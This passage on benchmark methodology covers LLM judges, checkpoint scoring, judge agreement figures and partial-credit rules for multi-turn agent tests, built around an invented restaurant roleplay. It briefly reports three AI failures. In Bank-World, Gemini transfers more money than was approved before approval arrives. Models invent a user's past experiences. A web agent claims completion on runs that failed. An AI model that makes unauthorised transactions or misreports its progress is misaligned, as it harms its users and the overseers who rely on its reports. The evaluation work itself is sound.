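One benchmark can use all three methods. Kim and colleagues used code to search a speaker's words in one-minute spoken conversations for a secret, such as the name of a holiday cottage. When two speakers had to agree on a rehearsal room, a model reported their final choice, which the researchers compared with the known answer. A model judged role adherence directly. When speakers haggled over a price, a model had to confirm that they had agreed on a number, and the number also had to appear in the transcript, which is an easy way to catch a judging model that makes one up.

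#### Exact checks

Exact checks work best when a question can be answered in only a few ways. GoodAI's story test requires a single digit, and its shopping-list test requires JSON, a structured text format that code can read. But a required format can cause failures. One agent returned the right items inside an extra layer labelled "shopping_list", and the code couldn't find them. An agent playing a restaurant customer also can't answer in JSON without leaving the role.

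Code that searches ordinary sentences needs a list of acceptable answers. In the spy test, "a way to get across a river" can mean a boat, a raft, a kayak or a bridge. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues found that sensible replies sometimes failed because they contained none of the listed words.

The restaurant's last checkpoint has a similar problem. If the customer drank lemonade, a search for "lemonade" would also accept "Not the lemonade, I had the cider." Rejecting every reply that mentions another drink would wrongly fail "Lemonade, though I nearly chose the cider." A practical solution is to use code to judge replies that name only one drink on the menu and contain no word such as "not", and send the rest to a model.

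#### Extraction followed by code

In GoodAI's directions test, GPT-4 turbo converts the agent's route into a list of moves. Code then follows the moves on a grid and checks where they end. GPT-4 turbo doesn't need to know the right destination, so it can't adjust the moves to end there.

In the trigger test, code first measures how much of the expected sentence appears in the reply in the same order. If the overlap is too small, GPT-4 turbo looks for the relevant passage and copies it out, and code measures the overlap again. The second measurement helps when the agent gives the right sentence in the middle of a long reply.

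#### Direct verdicts

Some requirements, such as sounding like a customer, are too broad to reduce to a fixed format that code can check. A model can judge them more easily, but it may also reward a reply that only appears to meet them.

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long-term emotional support, used GPT-4o to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on measures that included accurate use of the user's past experiences. Without access to those experiences, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 2.95 on this measure and GPT-4o scored 1.84. The researchers attribute the relatively high scores mainly to models inventing plausible experiences. A check against a stored fact would have credited an invention only if it happened to be true.

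If a direct verdict is unavoidable, the builder should ask about one narrow requirement at a time, such as a single line from the role-adherence checklist.

### The restaurant test's two prompts

The restaurant test uses GPT-4 turbo both to extract orders and to decide whether the customer noticed the wrong dish.

The extraction prompt contains the order form described earlier and instructions to read only the customer's final reply and record only what is newly ordered. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues nevertheless found that the model sometimes recorded a question about a dish or a repeated mention as a new order, and sometimes failed to match an order to the menu. The invented replies below show how these mistakes could affect a run.

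| Customer's reply | What the model records | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "A lemonade, please. Is there cream in the soup?" | Lemonade and soup | False failure at checkpoint 1, because the customer seems to have ordered food too early |
| "Pity about the trout. I'll have the pie." | Trout and pie | False failure at checkpoint 3, because the trout is unavailable |
| "What is the lamb stew like?" | Lamb stew | False pass at checkpoint 3, and the waiter brings an order nobody placed |
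| "I'll take the fish", when the menu has only one fish dish | An item that isn't on the menu | False failure at checkpoint 2 |

The prompt already warned the model about repeated mentions, so a firmer warning may not be enough. A better form would have separate fields for dishes the customer orders, asks about and turns down, and would require the exact words of the order. Code could confirm that those words appear in the reply and that the dish's name and number match the menu. If the form's entries contradict each other, the program should request a new form before failing the agent.

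The other prompt presents the model as an assistant in a customer experience department and explains that customers sometimes receive the wrong meal. The model answers only "true" or "false" when asked whether this customer noticed the mistake. Noticing counts even if the customer doesn't complain.

That rule is hard to apply to a polite "Thank you". The judge evidently didn't always give the benefit of the doubt, since many runs ended at this point. The judge could instead be asked whether the customer said the dish was wrong, which both people and models can check.

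The wording of the prompt also doesn't name the two dishes, although the program knows both. The builder could replace it with a form that has these fields:

- the customer's exact words about the dish;
- whether those words say that the dish is wrong;
- which dish the customer claims to have ordered, if any;
- whether the customer decides to keep the dish.

Code can compare the claimed order with the stored one. The same form works when the waiter brings the right dish, as long as the judge's prompt doesn't suggest that something has gone wrong. Otherwise, the prompt could lead the judge to report false alarms in addition to the agent's own.

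### Why a false failure costs more when the test stops

Suppose an agent always replies correctly, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of correct replies at each of the restaurant's five checkpoints. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of full marks is:

0.95⁵ = 0.774

The perfect agent therefore gets full marks only 77% of the time. To find its average score, the builder adds up the chances of reaching and passing each checkpoint, each worth 0.2:

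0.2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) = 0.86

If the test continued after each failure, the same judge would give an average score of 0.95. Stopping at the first failure raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.14, because the agent also loses credit for the checkpoints it never reaches.

| False failures at each checkpoint | Perfect agent gets full marks | Average if the test stops | Average if the test continues |
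|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 77% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.74 | 0.90 |

These mistakes can also change which agent looks better. Two agents might both play the customer perfectly, but one orders in short, plain sentences while the other chats about the menu. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the first agent's replies and 10% of the second's, their average scores would be 0.97 and 0.74.

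Early judging mistakes lower the score most. A perfect agent loses the whole point if it is wrongly failed at the first checkpoint, but only 0.2 at the last. The first order therefore deserves especially careful checking, even though it is the easiest step for the agent.

After a false pass, the meal continues, possibly with a wrong stored order that causes a later failure. A reviewer should therefore read the whole run, not only the last reply.

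### Correcting scores by hand

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues corrected mistakes in the automatic scores. For example, they removed credit where the judge had accepted the wrong joke and restored it for the shopping list with the extra label. Their results files keep the original scores and explanations alongside the corrections so that others can check the changes.

A false failure in the restaurant test was harder to correct because the rest of the meal was never played out. To decide how many extra points to give, the researchers checked the agent's other runs for evidence that it could complete the remaining steps.

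This is reasonable if the only alternative is to keep a score known to be wrong, but it can introduce bias. Suppose an agent scores 1.0 in two runs and gets a false failure at the second checkpoint in a third. Raising the third score to 1.0 makes the agent look perfectly consistent, but it might have failed to notice the wrong dish in that run, and two good runs are weak evidence that it wouldn't have. The correction also makes the three scores less independent, so they vary less than scores from three complete runs would.

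If the judge wrongly fails the same reply in every run, the agent has no complete run to show what it can do. It may get less credit than an equally good agent that the judge misread only once.

A run that ends early attracts attention, whereas a false pass can look like an ordinary success. If reviewers check only the early endings, their corrections will mostly raise scores. Reviewers may also be more generous to an agent they know, a particular risk when a company tests its own product. Reviewing some apparently successful runs reduces the first problem, and hiding the agents' names reduces the second.

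A better repair is to return the conversation to the point of the wrong verdict, correct the verdict and continue the meal from there. This is straightforward when the restaurant test runs alone. In a mixed conversation, the continuation could also change the timing of the other tests, so the builder may have to rerun everything after that point. If that is impractical, the builder should record the later checkpoints as unknown.

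### What agreement figures measure

Studies often report how well a judge agrees with people or with other judges. The simplest figure is the percentage of verdicts that match, but this can be high by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of replies at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In each of the two invented samples below, a judge and a person agree on 26 of 30 replies.

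| Sample | Both pass | Both fail | Only the judge passes | Only the person passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 87% | 0.73 |
| Mostly correct replies | 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 87% | 0.26 |

In the second sample, the person marked three replies as failures, and the judge did so for only one of them. The low kappa is a warning that the judge may miss failures, but three failures are too few to measure how often it does.

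Three recent benchmarks report different versions of kappa, so small differences between their figures mean little.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MultiTurn | Three model judges with one another | 77,481 yes/no decisions | 0.835 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Best of six model judges with people | 1,712 yes/no decisions | 0.873 |
| ES-MemEval, answers | GPT-4o with people | 50 examples, scored 0–2 | 0.69–0.72 |
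| ES-MemEval, summaries | GPT-4o with people | 40 examples, scored 0–5 | 0.60–0.78 |
| ES-MemEval, conversations | GPT-4o with people | 30 examples, scored 1–5 | 0.19–0.57 |

#### Agreement between models

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on long Chinese conversations. For most tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged each requirement separately. The three judges usually agreed (kappa = 0.835), but they could all have made the same mistake.

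Despite this level of agreement, some judges gave higher scores than others. Qwen gave the tested models an average of 63.8%, compared with 59.0% from GPT-5.2. The largest gap for a single model was 8.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' rankings were still almost the same under every judge.

The judges differed most on tasks where the model had to hold back from an action because its conditions weren't met. Their average scores on these tasks ranged from 51.1% to 60.8%, a spread of 9.7 points, compared with 2.7 points on tasks that involved picking out the right objects. Deciding whether a customer has objected to a wrong dish is probably closer to the harder kind of judgement, so the overall kappa may not apply to it.

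#### Agreement with people

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) compared six model judges with human graders on spoken conversations. For each conversation, people had broken down a good final reply into yes/no requirements, such as not mentioning leather products. The best judge, o4 Mini, reached a kappa of 0.873 with the human graders, and the worst, DeepSeek V3.1, reached 0.765.

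This is stronger evidence than agreement among models, but the graded replies came from only two of the systems in the benchmark, GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge may do worse on replies written in a different style. Kappa also combines false passes and false failures, so it doesn't show how often the judge would fail a correct reply and end the restaurant test.

A conversation in this benchmark passes only if the reply meets every requirement. Gosai and colleagues report 93% agreement between the judge and people. If that rate applied independently to each of four requirements, the judge and a person would agree on all four only about 75% of the time.

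Both the judge and the graded output were text-based, even though the users spoke. Kim and colleagues found that judging speech by its text can miss bad audio. In about 5% of sessions with Raon-SpeechChat, the text was coherent but the audio was nonsense on another subject. They used speech recognition to find these sessions and recorded them again. For this reason, a judge should evaluate what the other speaker received.

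#### When kappa is very low

The kappa of 0.19 in *ES-MemEval* comes from conversations by a Mistral model that could retrieve parts of the user's history. GPT-4o and the human raters gave the same score 86.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the human ratings, most of which were at the top of the scale.

That explanation is plausible, as the invented example shows. But it doesn't establish that the judge was reliable, because a sample with almost no poor conversations can't test whether GPT-4o would identify one. When GPT-4o had the full history, kappa was 0.57 and exact agreement was 70%, so the two measures rank the conditions in opposite orders.

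GPT-4o also judged its own conversations in this benchmark. With access to the user's history, it gave itself 5.00 out of 5 on all three measures. The replies may have been good, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but when every reply gets full marks, the scores can't distinguish good replies from excellent ones. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, judges gave models from their own family only 0.4 points extra, which is consistent with chance. Gosai and colleagues avoided the issue by not using any model they were testing as a judge, which is the safer policy when other judges are available.

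### Validating a judge

Published agreement figures can help a builder choose a judge, but the builder still has to test it on the replies it will see.

#### Label replies for each checkpoint

The builder should collect replies from several agents and have two people label them separately, without seeing the agent's name or the judge's verdict. The sample should include both correct and incorrect replies for every checkpoint, because a judge that is accurate on drink orders may still make mistakes on complaints. If the two people often disagree, the builder should rewrite the criterion before assessing the judge.

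Incorrect replies may be rare at the easy checkpoints, so the builder can write some by making small changes to correct ones, such as turning "I'll have the pie" into "I nearly had the pie." Ye and colleagues used altered replies like this to test their code checker. They also gave it replies that deserved full marks, to see whether it rejected any. The restaurant sample should also include the documented problem cases: questions about dishes, repeated mentions and shortened names.

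If the builder uses the labels to improve the judge's prompt, some labels should stay hidden until the end. Otherwise, the judge may look accurate only because the builder has fixed its mistakes on the same replies used to test it.

#### Measure false failures and false passes separately

The two rates have different denominators:

- False-failure rate: correct replies that the judge fails, divided by all correct replies.
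- False-pass rate: incorrect replies that the judge passes, divided by all incorrect replies.

For example, a judge that fails 4 of 100 correct replies and passes 6 of 50 incorrect ones is right 93% of the time, but its false-failure rate is 4% and its false-pass rate is 12%. The builder should also compare these rates between agents.

A judge that makes no mistakes on 60 correct replies could still plausibly have a true false-failure rate of about 5%. At that rate, a perfect agent would miss full marks in almost a quarter of runs. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct replies judged without a mistake.

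#### Use a second judge before stopping

A second judge, preferably from another company, can check each failure before the test ends. If each judge wrongly fails 5% of correct replies and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly fail only 0.25% of them. The benefit will be smaller in practice because models often misjudge the same replies.

Accepting a reply whenever either judge passes it also lets through more wrong ones. Two judges that each pass 10% of incorrect replies could together pass 19%. It is therefore better to treat a disagreement as unresolved and let a person decide afterwards.

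The conversation can usually continue until a reviewer settles the disagreement. If the judges disagree about whether the customer complained, the waiter can apologise and bring the right dish as though the complaint were clear. A reviewer who later decides that the customer didn't complain can remove the credit from that point on. This uses a few extra turns, but stopping wrongly would lose the rest of the run.

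If the disagreement is about what the customer ordered, the waiter can ask, "Shall I put that down as your order?" This doesn't name a dish, so it doesn't hint at the correct answer. The builder should record each time the waiter asks this, because it gives the agent an extra chance to clarify its reply.

#### Review every early ending

A person should read every run that ends early and decide whether the agent or the judge made the mistake. The reviewer should also read a random sample of complete runs to look for false passes. For each correction, the results should keep the original verdict, the new one and the reason.

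The builder should repeat the labelled test whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. Running old replies through the new judge before scoring new ones shows whether a change in scores comes from the agent or the judge.

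## Turning checkpoints into a partial-credit score

After the judge passes or fails each reply, the builder has to combine the verdicts into a score. The choice of rule can change which agent scores highest, even if the verdicts stay the same.

### Five rules and four runs

The table describes four invented runs of the restaurant test. The waiter carries on after every failure, so each run has all five verdicts.

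| Run | What the customer does | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gets everything right | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | Accepts the wrong dish but remembers the drink | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | Orders food too early, then gets everything right | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | Accepts the wrong dish and forgets the drink | 1, 2, 3 |

In the formulas below, n is the number of checkpoints, vᵢ is 1 if the agent passes checkpoint i and 0 if it fails, and wᵢ is the weight of that checkpoint.

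| Rule | Score for one run |
|---|---|
| Full pass only | 1 if every vᵢ is 1, otherwise 0 |
| Fraction passed | (v₁ + … + vₙ) ÷ n |
| Stop-at-first-failure | Checkpoints passed before the first failure ÷ n |
| Weighted | (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ) |
| Compulsory | 0 if the agent fails a compulsory checkpoint, otherwise one of the partial scores above |

For the weighted score, suppose noticing the wrong dish has a weight of 3, remembering the drink 2, and each other checkpoint 1. For the compulsory score, suppose the agent must notice the wrong dish, and the fraction of checkpoints passed determines the rest of the score.

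| Run | Full pass only | Fraction passed | Stop-at-first-failure | Weighted | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0 |

Runs B and C pass the same fraction of checkpoints. Stop-at-first-failure scoring gives C zero because the agent ordered its food one message early. It gives B and D the same score, although the agent remembered the drink in B but not in D. A company that wants an agent to refuse the wrong goods would prefer C to B, and the weighted and compulsory scores both rank C higher.

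### What stop-at-first-failure leaves out

The calculation used earlier for judge errors also applies to an agent's own mistakes. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of passing each checkpoint it reaches, whatever happened before.

| Checkpoint | Chance of reaching it | Chance of reaching and passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
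| 5 | 0.656 | 0.590 |

The mean score is:

0.2 × (0.900 + 0.810 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) = 0.74

The chance of a full pass is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. For n checkpoints, each with a pass chance of p, the mean score is p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (n(1 − p)), which is 0.74 here. Both numbers match the earlier figures for a perfect agent whose judge wrongly fails 10% of its replies, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a weak agent from a bad judge.

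Few runs score near 0.74. In this example, 59% get full marks, 10% score zero, and only about 14% score 0.6 or 0.8.

The drink question comes up in only 66% of the runs. For an agent with a 0.7 chance of passing each checkpoint, it comes up in 24%. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o-mini accepted the wrong dish in every mixed run, so those runs contain no evidence about whether it still remembered its drink.

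The order of the checkpoints also implicitly weights them. Suppose an agent passes one checkpoint half the time and each of the others 90% of the time. Its mean score is 0.41 if the weak checkpoint comes first, 0.63 if it comes fourth and 0.68 if it comes last, while the full-pass rate is 0.33 in each case. GoodAI put the drink order first because meals start that way, but under this rule a weakness there lowers the mean score about three times as much as a weakness in noticing the wrong dish.

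Early points can also be easy to earn. A program that answers every message with "A lemonade, please" scores 0.2 on the restaurant test if lemonade is on the menu. If the test continued after failures and the score were the fraction of checkpoints passed, the program would score 0.4, because it would also answer the final question correctly. Running a few such programs shows how much of a score can be earned without understanding.

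Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a similar pattern when GPT-5.5 worked through 165 tasks on websites. On average, the agent's estimate of its own progress rose by 23.6 percentage points after the first action and 19.0 after the second, but by only 4.2 after the sixth. Those estimates are weak evidence, since the agent reported being completely finished in seven runs that failed. The researchers also checked progress against the websites themselves. In 40 failed runs where the agent used up all its actions, it had completed an average of 56.2% of the subgoals at its best point, and never all of them. An agent can collect more than half the partial credit on tasks it never finishes.

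### Going on after a failure

The builder has three options after a failed checkpoint.

| Option | What the later verdicts measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing, because there are none | Later abilities go untested |
| Carry on as if nothing had happened | Whether the agent copes with the results of its own mistake | One mistake can cause several failures |
| Repair the conversation and carry on | Later abilities after outside help | The agent has not earned its position |

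*EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tests programming agents over several rounds of instructions, stops at the first failure. It argues that a broken program can cause trouble in every later round and make the original fault hard to find. Repairing the program would isolate the difficulty of each round, but it would also inflate scores. Later rounds would no longer depend on the agent's own earlier work, and that dependence is the reason for testing over several rounds. The paper acknowledges that stopping may underestimate agents that could have recovered.

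This is a good argument against mixing repaired and unrepaired results in one score, but a weaker one against making repairs at all, because the builder can still calculate the stop-at-first-failure score from the verdicts before the first repair. The later verdicts add information, though they require a few more turns.

Some repairs in the restaurant roleplay are easy. If the customer accepts the lamb stew, the waiter can return and say, "I'm so sorry, that was for another table. Here is your mushroom pie." Nobody has mentioned the drink, so the last checkpoint still works.

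If the customer never chooses a second dish, the waiter could choose one, but the fourth checkpoint would then test whether the agent remembers the waiter's choice instead of its own. If the agent has written both sides of the conversation, nothing the waiter says can fix that, so the builder would have to replace the agent's reply with a prepared one.

*Switchcraft* (2026), which chooses between models for tasks that involve tools, scores one set of multi-turn tests by starting each turn from the correct earlier conversation and the correct state of files and accounts. A mistake can't affect later turns, but the agent also can't correct it later. The score measures how well a model handles each turn given a correct history, which may differ from how well it would do after several turns of its own.

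#### Pass rates among the runs that got there

The other checkpoints can be scored the same way as the planted error, by counting how many runs reached each one and how many of those passed it. These counts separate agents that get stuck early from agents that fail near the end.

In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), agents had to reach a series of places in order. Google's Gemini reached the first stop in 70.0% of the 180 tasks, and OpenAI's Sol did so in 67.8%. But Gemini reached the first stop and then failed in 43.3% of all tasks, compared with 23.9% for Sol. Of the tasks in which they reached the first stop, Gemini therefore finished about 38% and Sol about 65%.

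The comparison is reasonably fair because both agents reached the first stop about equally often.

#### Losing credit that was already earned

An agent can also undo its own success, as when a customer sends back the stew but later agrees to pay for it. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a test of agents that build websites in stages, handles this by repeating every passed check after each later edit. Gan and colleagues record both the agent's current progress and the highest progress it has reached. Recording both in the restaurant test can distinguish a customer who never noticed the mistake from one who noticed it and later gave in.

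### Credit for parts and credit for the whole

*ToolTurns* scores the same dialogues in two ways. Each dialogue contains three requests that the agent has to resolve with tools:

- request success = requests resolved ÷ all requests
- dialogue success = dialogues with all three requests resolved ÷ all dialogues

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69.6% of requests and 39.8% of dialogues, the best result on both measures. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed 0.696³, or about 34%, of the dialogues. The actual rate was higher because successes tended to occur in the same dialogues. Some problems may be easier, or an agent that finds the right tool early may keep benefiting from it. In the restaurant example, the same clustering would raise the full-pass rate above the 59% calculated earlier.

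A builder can't calculate one of these figures from the other. Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of opening requests, 65.4% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second follow-ups. With those rates, anywhere from about 9% to 65% of dialogues could succeed, depending on how the failures overlapped. Still, the two measures ranked the nine models almost identically, so the choice of measure matters more for deciding whether an agent is good enough than which agent is best.

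#### Hard and soft progress

A checkpoint may itself contain several requirements. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, had agents plan a group trip for one traveller at a time. Each traveller could ask for things that depended on earlier plans, such as dinner with a particular person on the second day. The researchers calculated two progress scores for each task:

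- hard progress = travellers whose whole plan is right ÷ all travellers
- soft progress = the share of requirements met for each traveller, averaged over all travellers

An agent that meets nine of ten requirements for every traveller scores 0 on hard progress and 0.9 on soft progress. In the actual tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.01 on hard progress and 0.62 on soft progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on hard progress, at 0.06, but lower on soft progress, at 0.44. No agent planned a complete group trip correctly.

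"Success" can also mean different things within one benchmark. For group travel, He and colleagues count a task as successful if the final plan satisfies everyone. For web searches that add one condition at a time, only the last answer has to be right. One agent with a keyword-search memory therefore had a 28% success rate on these searches but a progress score of only 9%. If success required every step, the progress score could not be lower than the success rate, because each successful task would have a progress score of 100%. A builder who counts only the final drink question would get the same kind of result, since an agent can accept the wrong dish and still name its lemonade.

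#### Four scores for the same work

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 tasks that involved researching a subject online and producing a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has several checkpoints, each with several steps. The best agent was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

| Measure | What earns credit | Comet's score |
|---|---|---|
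| Success rate | A task with every step right | 2.7% |
| Successful checkpoints | A checkpoint with every step right | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | The share of steps right in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | The share of all steps right | 64.7% |

The last two measures differ because averaging over checkpoints gives a short checkpoint as much weight as a long one. Suppose an agent completes both steps of one checkpoint and two of the eight steps of another. Its average checkpoint fraction is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.63, but its step fraction is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40.

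One of Comet's slide decks had an average checkpoint fraction of 54% and a step fraction of 59%, yet Gill and colleagues considered it practically unusable. Only 14% of its checkpoints were completely right, so in this case the stricter measure better reflected the deck's quality.

A builder who combines several roleplays faces the same choice. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) calculates the fraction of checkpoints an agent passes in each question, then averages over questions, so every question counts equally. With this method, an agent that passed all five restaurant checkpoints and none of the seven in the bicycle-shop interview would score 0.50. Pooling the checkpoints would give 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42.

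That benchmark also gives credit when an agent fails to notice that a question is ambiguous but happens to answer correctly. This is sensible for measuring progress towards an answer, but in a test of whether an agent notices problems, it would credit lucky answers.

### Choosing weights

Unequal weights let the builder penalize serious failures more than minor ones. In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, an agent loses far more credit for leaking personal information or exceeding a fixed budget than for making a cosmetic mistake. According to the paper, these weights prevent an agent from hiding an unsafe action behind many routine successes.

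Weights reduce that problem but can't eliminate it. If one critical check has a weight of 5 and 20 routine checks each have a weight of 1, an agent that fails only the critical check still scores 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8.

A criterion with a large weight can also have little influence on the ranking if the models score similarly on it. *ToolTurns* has a separate rubric for dialogue quality that gives consistency and efficiency a weight of 0.20 each. The nine models scored between 0.836 and 0.924 on consistency, and between 0.433 and 0.696 on efficiency. Consistency could therefore add at most 0.018 to the gap between two models' total scores, while efficiency could add up to 0.053.

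GPT-5.4-mini came first on this rubric, with a particularly large lead in efficiency, but it resolved 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. An agent can make few, tidy tool calls and write fluently without giving users what they asked for.

In the restaurant roleplay, a checkpoint that every agent passes doesn't affect their ranking, however much weight it has. The builder should choose the weights before seeing the results, then recalculate the scores with equal weights and report any change in which agent ranks first.

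### Compulsory checkpoints

Some failures make the rest of the work worthless. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. For tasks without further messages from a user, the score is:

score = G × (weight of the requirements met ÷ total weight)

G is 1 if the agent meets every compulsory requirement and 0 otherwise. For conversations with a simulated bank employee, half the score comes from automatic checks and half from weighted requirements, again multiplied by G.

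In one attempt, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650. It submitted a request for $51,800, checked its status, and transferred the larger amount while the request was still pending. A manager approved the request about three minutes later, but the attempt scored zero. In another attempt, Gemini waited for approval of the same amount and got full marks. The final balance would be the same in both cases, so checking only the balance would have missed the unauthorised payment.

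Mean scores and full passes can favour different agents under this rule, as two of the models showed on the tasks without further messages.

| Model | Attempts with zero | Partial score | Full pass | Mean score | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 28 | 77 | 0.513 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 4 | 84 | 0.438 | 42.0% |

Gemini has the higher mean because it earned partial credit more often, while Opus completed more attempts. With only 25 tasks, neither difference is reliable evidence that one model is better. But if a builder reports only one column, the choice of column determines which model looks better.

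Compulsory checks can also hide useful differences. On one task, all 32 attempts failed a compulsory calculation and scored zero, whatever else they got right. Rupawalla therefore keeps the separate verdicts. Across the 800 attempts at tasks without further messages, the agents made an acceptable main decision in 574 and completed the required actions in 401 of those. The zero scores alone would not show that the other 173 failed after an acceptable decision.

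In the restaurant test, it makes sense to give a score of zero to an agent that writes the waiter's lines, because the rest of the conversation then means little. Making it compulsory to notice the wrong dish would work poorly if most agents miss it, since nearly every score would be zero. A compulsory checkpoint also needs an especially reliable judge, because wrongly marking it as failed removes all the credit.

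### Penalties for extra answers

An agent can pass the colours test by listing every colour it has heard, but the name-list test penalises extra answers. The user has gone by five names, and Castillo-Bolado and colleagues use this formula:

score = names correct ÷ max(names expected, names given)

The last column below shows a stricter alternative, the number of correct names divided by the number of distinct names in the expected list and the agent's list combined.

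| Agent's answer | Without a penalty | With GoodAI's formula | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right and 2 wrong | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 |
| 4 right | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| 4 right and 1 wrong | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |

With the penalty, the agent that leaves out a name scores higher than the one that adds two wrong names. But GoodAI's formula penalises wrong names only when the list is too long, so an agent that remembers four names and knows there were five loses nothing by inventing the fifth. The stricter formula penalises that invented name.

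The penalty is especially useful when a test repeats. An agent that gives all five current names and all five from the previous round scores 0.50 with either formula, but would score 1.00 without a penalty. In the restaurant, a customer who answers the drink question with "Lemonade, or maybe cider" would score 0.50 for that checkpoint.

GoodAI applies the same idea to two other tests. The shopping-list score combines the number of items, the number that are correct and any that the agent invented. In the spy test, an agent loses credit for including interpretations of messages it never received.

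### Checklists tied to quoted sources

A partial score is unreliable if its checklist is wrong, and a language model that writes the checklist may add requirements that nobody gave the agent. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, reduce this risk by requiring a quotation for every item.

A model reads a task's instruction and its official tests and writes a checklist before it has seen any agent's work. Every item must include an exact quotation from the instruction, and a program confirms that the words are there. This produced 713 items for 87 tasks. A second model then reads the record of a run and marks each item as yes, no or undecided. It can't rely on the agent's claims to have done something, only on results that appear in the record. The score is:

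score = yes ÷ (yes + no)

The researchers can also add the official result as one more item. In one example, the record supported all nine items, but the official test rejected the saved file, so the score was 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90. They report separately whether any item in a run was marked no, because a run can score high despite a fatal mistake.

To test the method, they measured how often a run that passed the official test scored higher than one that failed, counting ties as half. Chance would give 0.5. The checklist reached 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same judge model gave each run a single overall rating, though the direct comparison leaves a small possibility that the checklist has no advantage. The checklist also agreed with 73% of people's preferences between runs, while the overall rating agreed with 61%.

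The checklist also showed differences that pass/fail scores missed. In each of 879 pairs of failed runs, one agent worked with written guidance for the task and the other worked without it. The score with guidance was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%.

Leaving undecided items out of a score is fair when the record is incomplete, but it can make the score look better supported than it is. On a set of software repairs, Qin and colleagues' judge left 42.1% of items undecided, and 58 of 74 pairs of successful and failed runs received the same score. They therefore report the share of items the judge could decide.

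The restaurant test also needs this figure. If the program crashes after the drink order, the agent has passed one checkpoint out of one, but a score of 1.0 would be misleading without a note that four checkpoints are missing. Leaving out the unreached checkpoints is also misleading when the agent's own failure ends the run, because an agent that passes the first checkpoint and fails the second would score 0.5 instead of 0.2.

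In the restaurant test, requiring quotations would expose the problem with early food orders, because the opening instruction doesn't forbid them. The builder should add a rule against them or drop the requirement. For the wrong dish, the quotation should come from the agent's order, because a line in the instruction would reveal the planted error.

A quotation shows where a requirement came from, but the list may still omit something important. The builder should reread the instruction and look for requirements that no checkpoint covers.

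### What a total can hide

Two agents can have the same mean score and need opposite fixes. In this invented example, each agent plays the restaurant customer ten times, and the test stops at the first failure.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.6 in all ten runs | 1.0 in six runs, 0 in four |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full passes | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Orders a drink | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
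| Orders a dish | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Orders another dish | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Notices the wrong dish | 0 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Remembers the drink | Never reached | 6 of 6 |

Agent E follows the meal perfectly until the waiter makes a mistake, and then it always accepts the mistake. Agent F sometimes refuses to play a customer, but makes no mistakes once it starts. F's developer should check the opening instruction and the speaker labels, which are unlikely to be the problem for E.

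In one Bank-World task, the agent had to divide the money from the sale of a truck and report accurately whether the bank had released the vehicle's title. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but met the reporting requirement in only four. GPT-6.1 Sol divided the money correctly in only two of its eight attempts but met the reporting requirement in all of them. Opus completed the whole task twice and Sol never did, but these full-pass rates don't show that the agents had opposite strengths.

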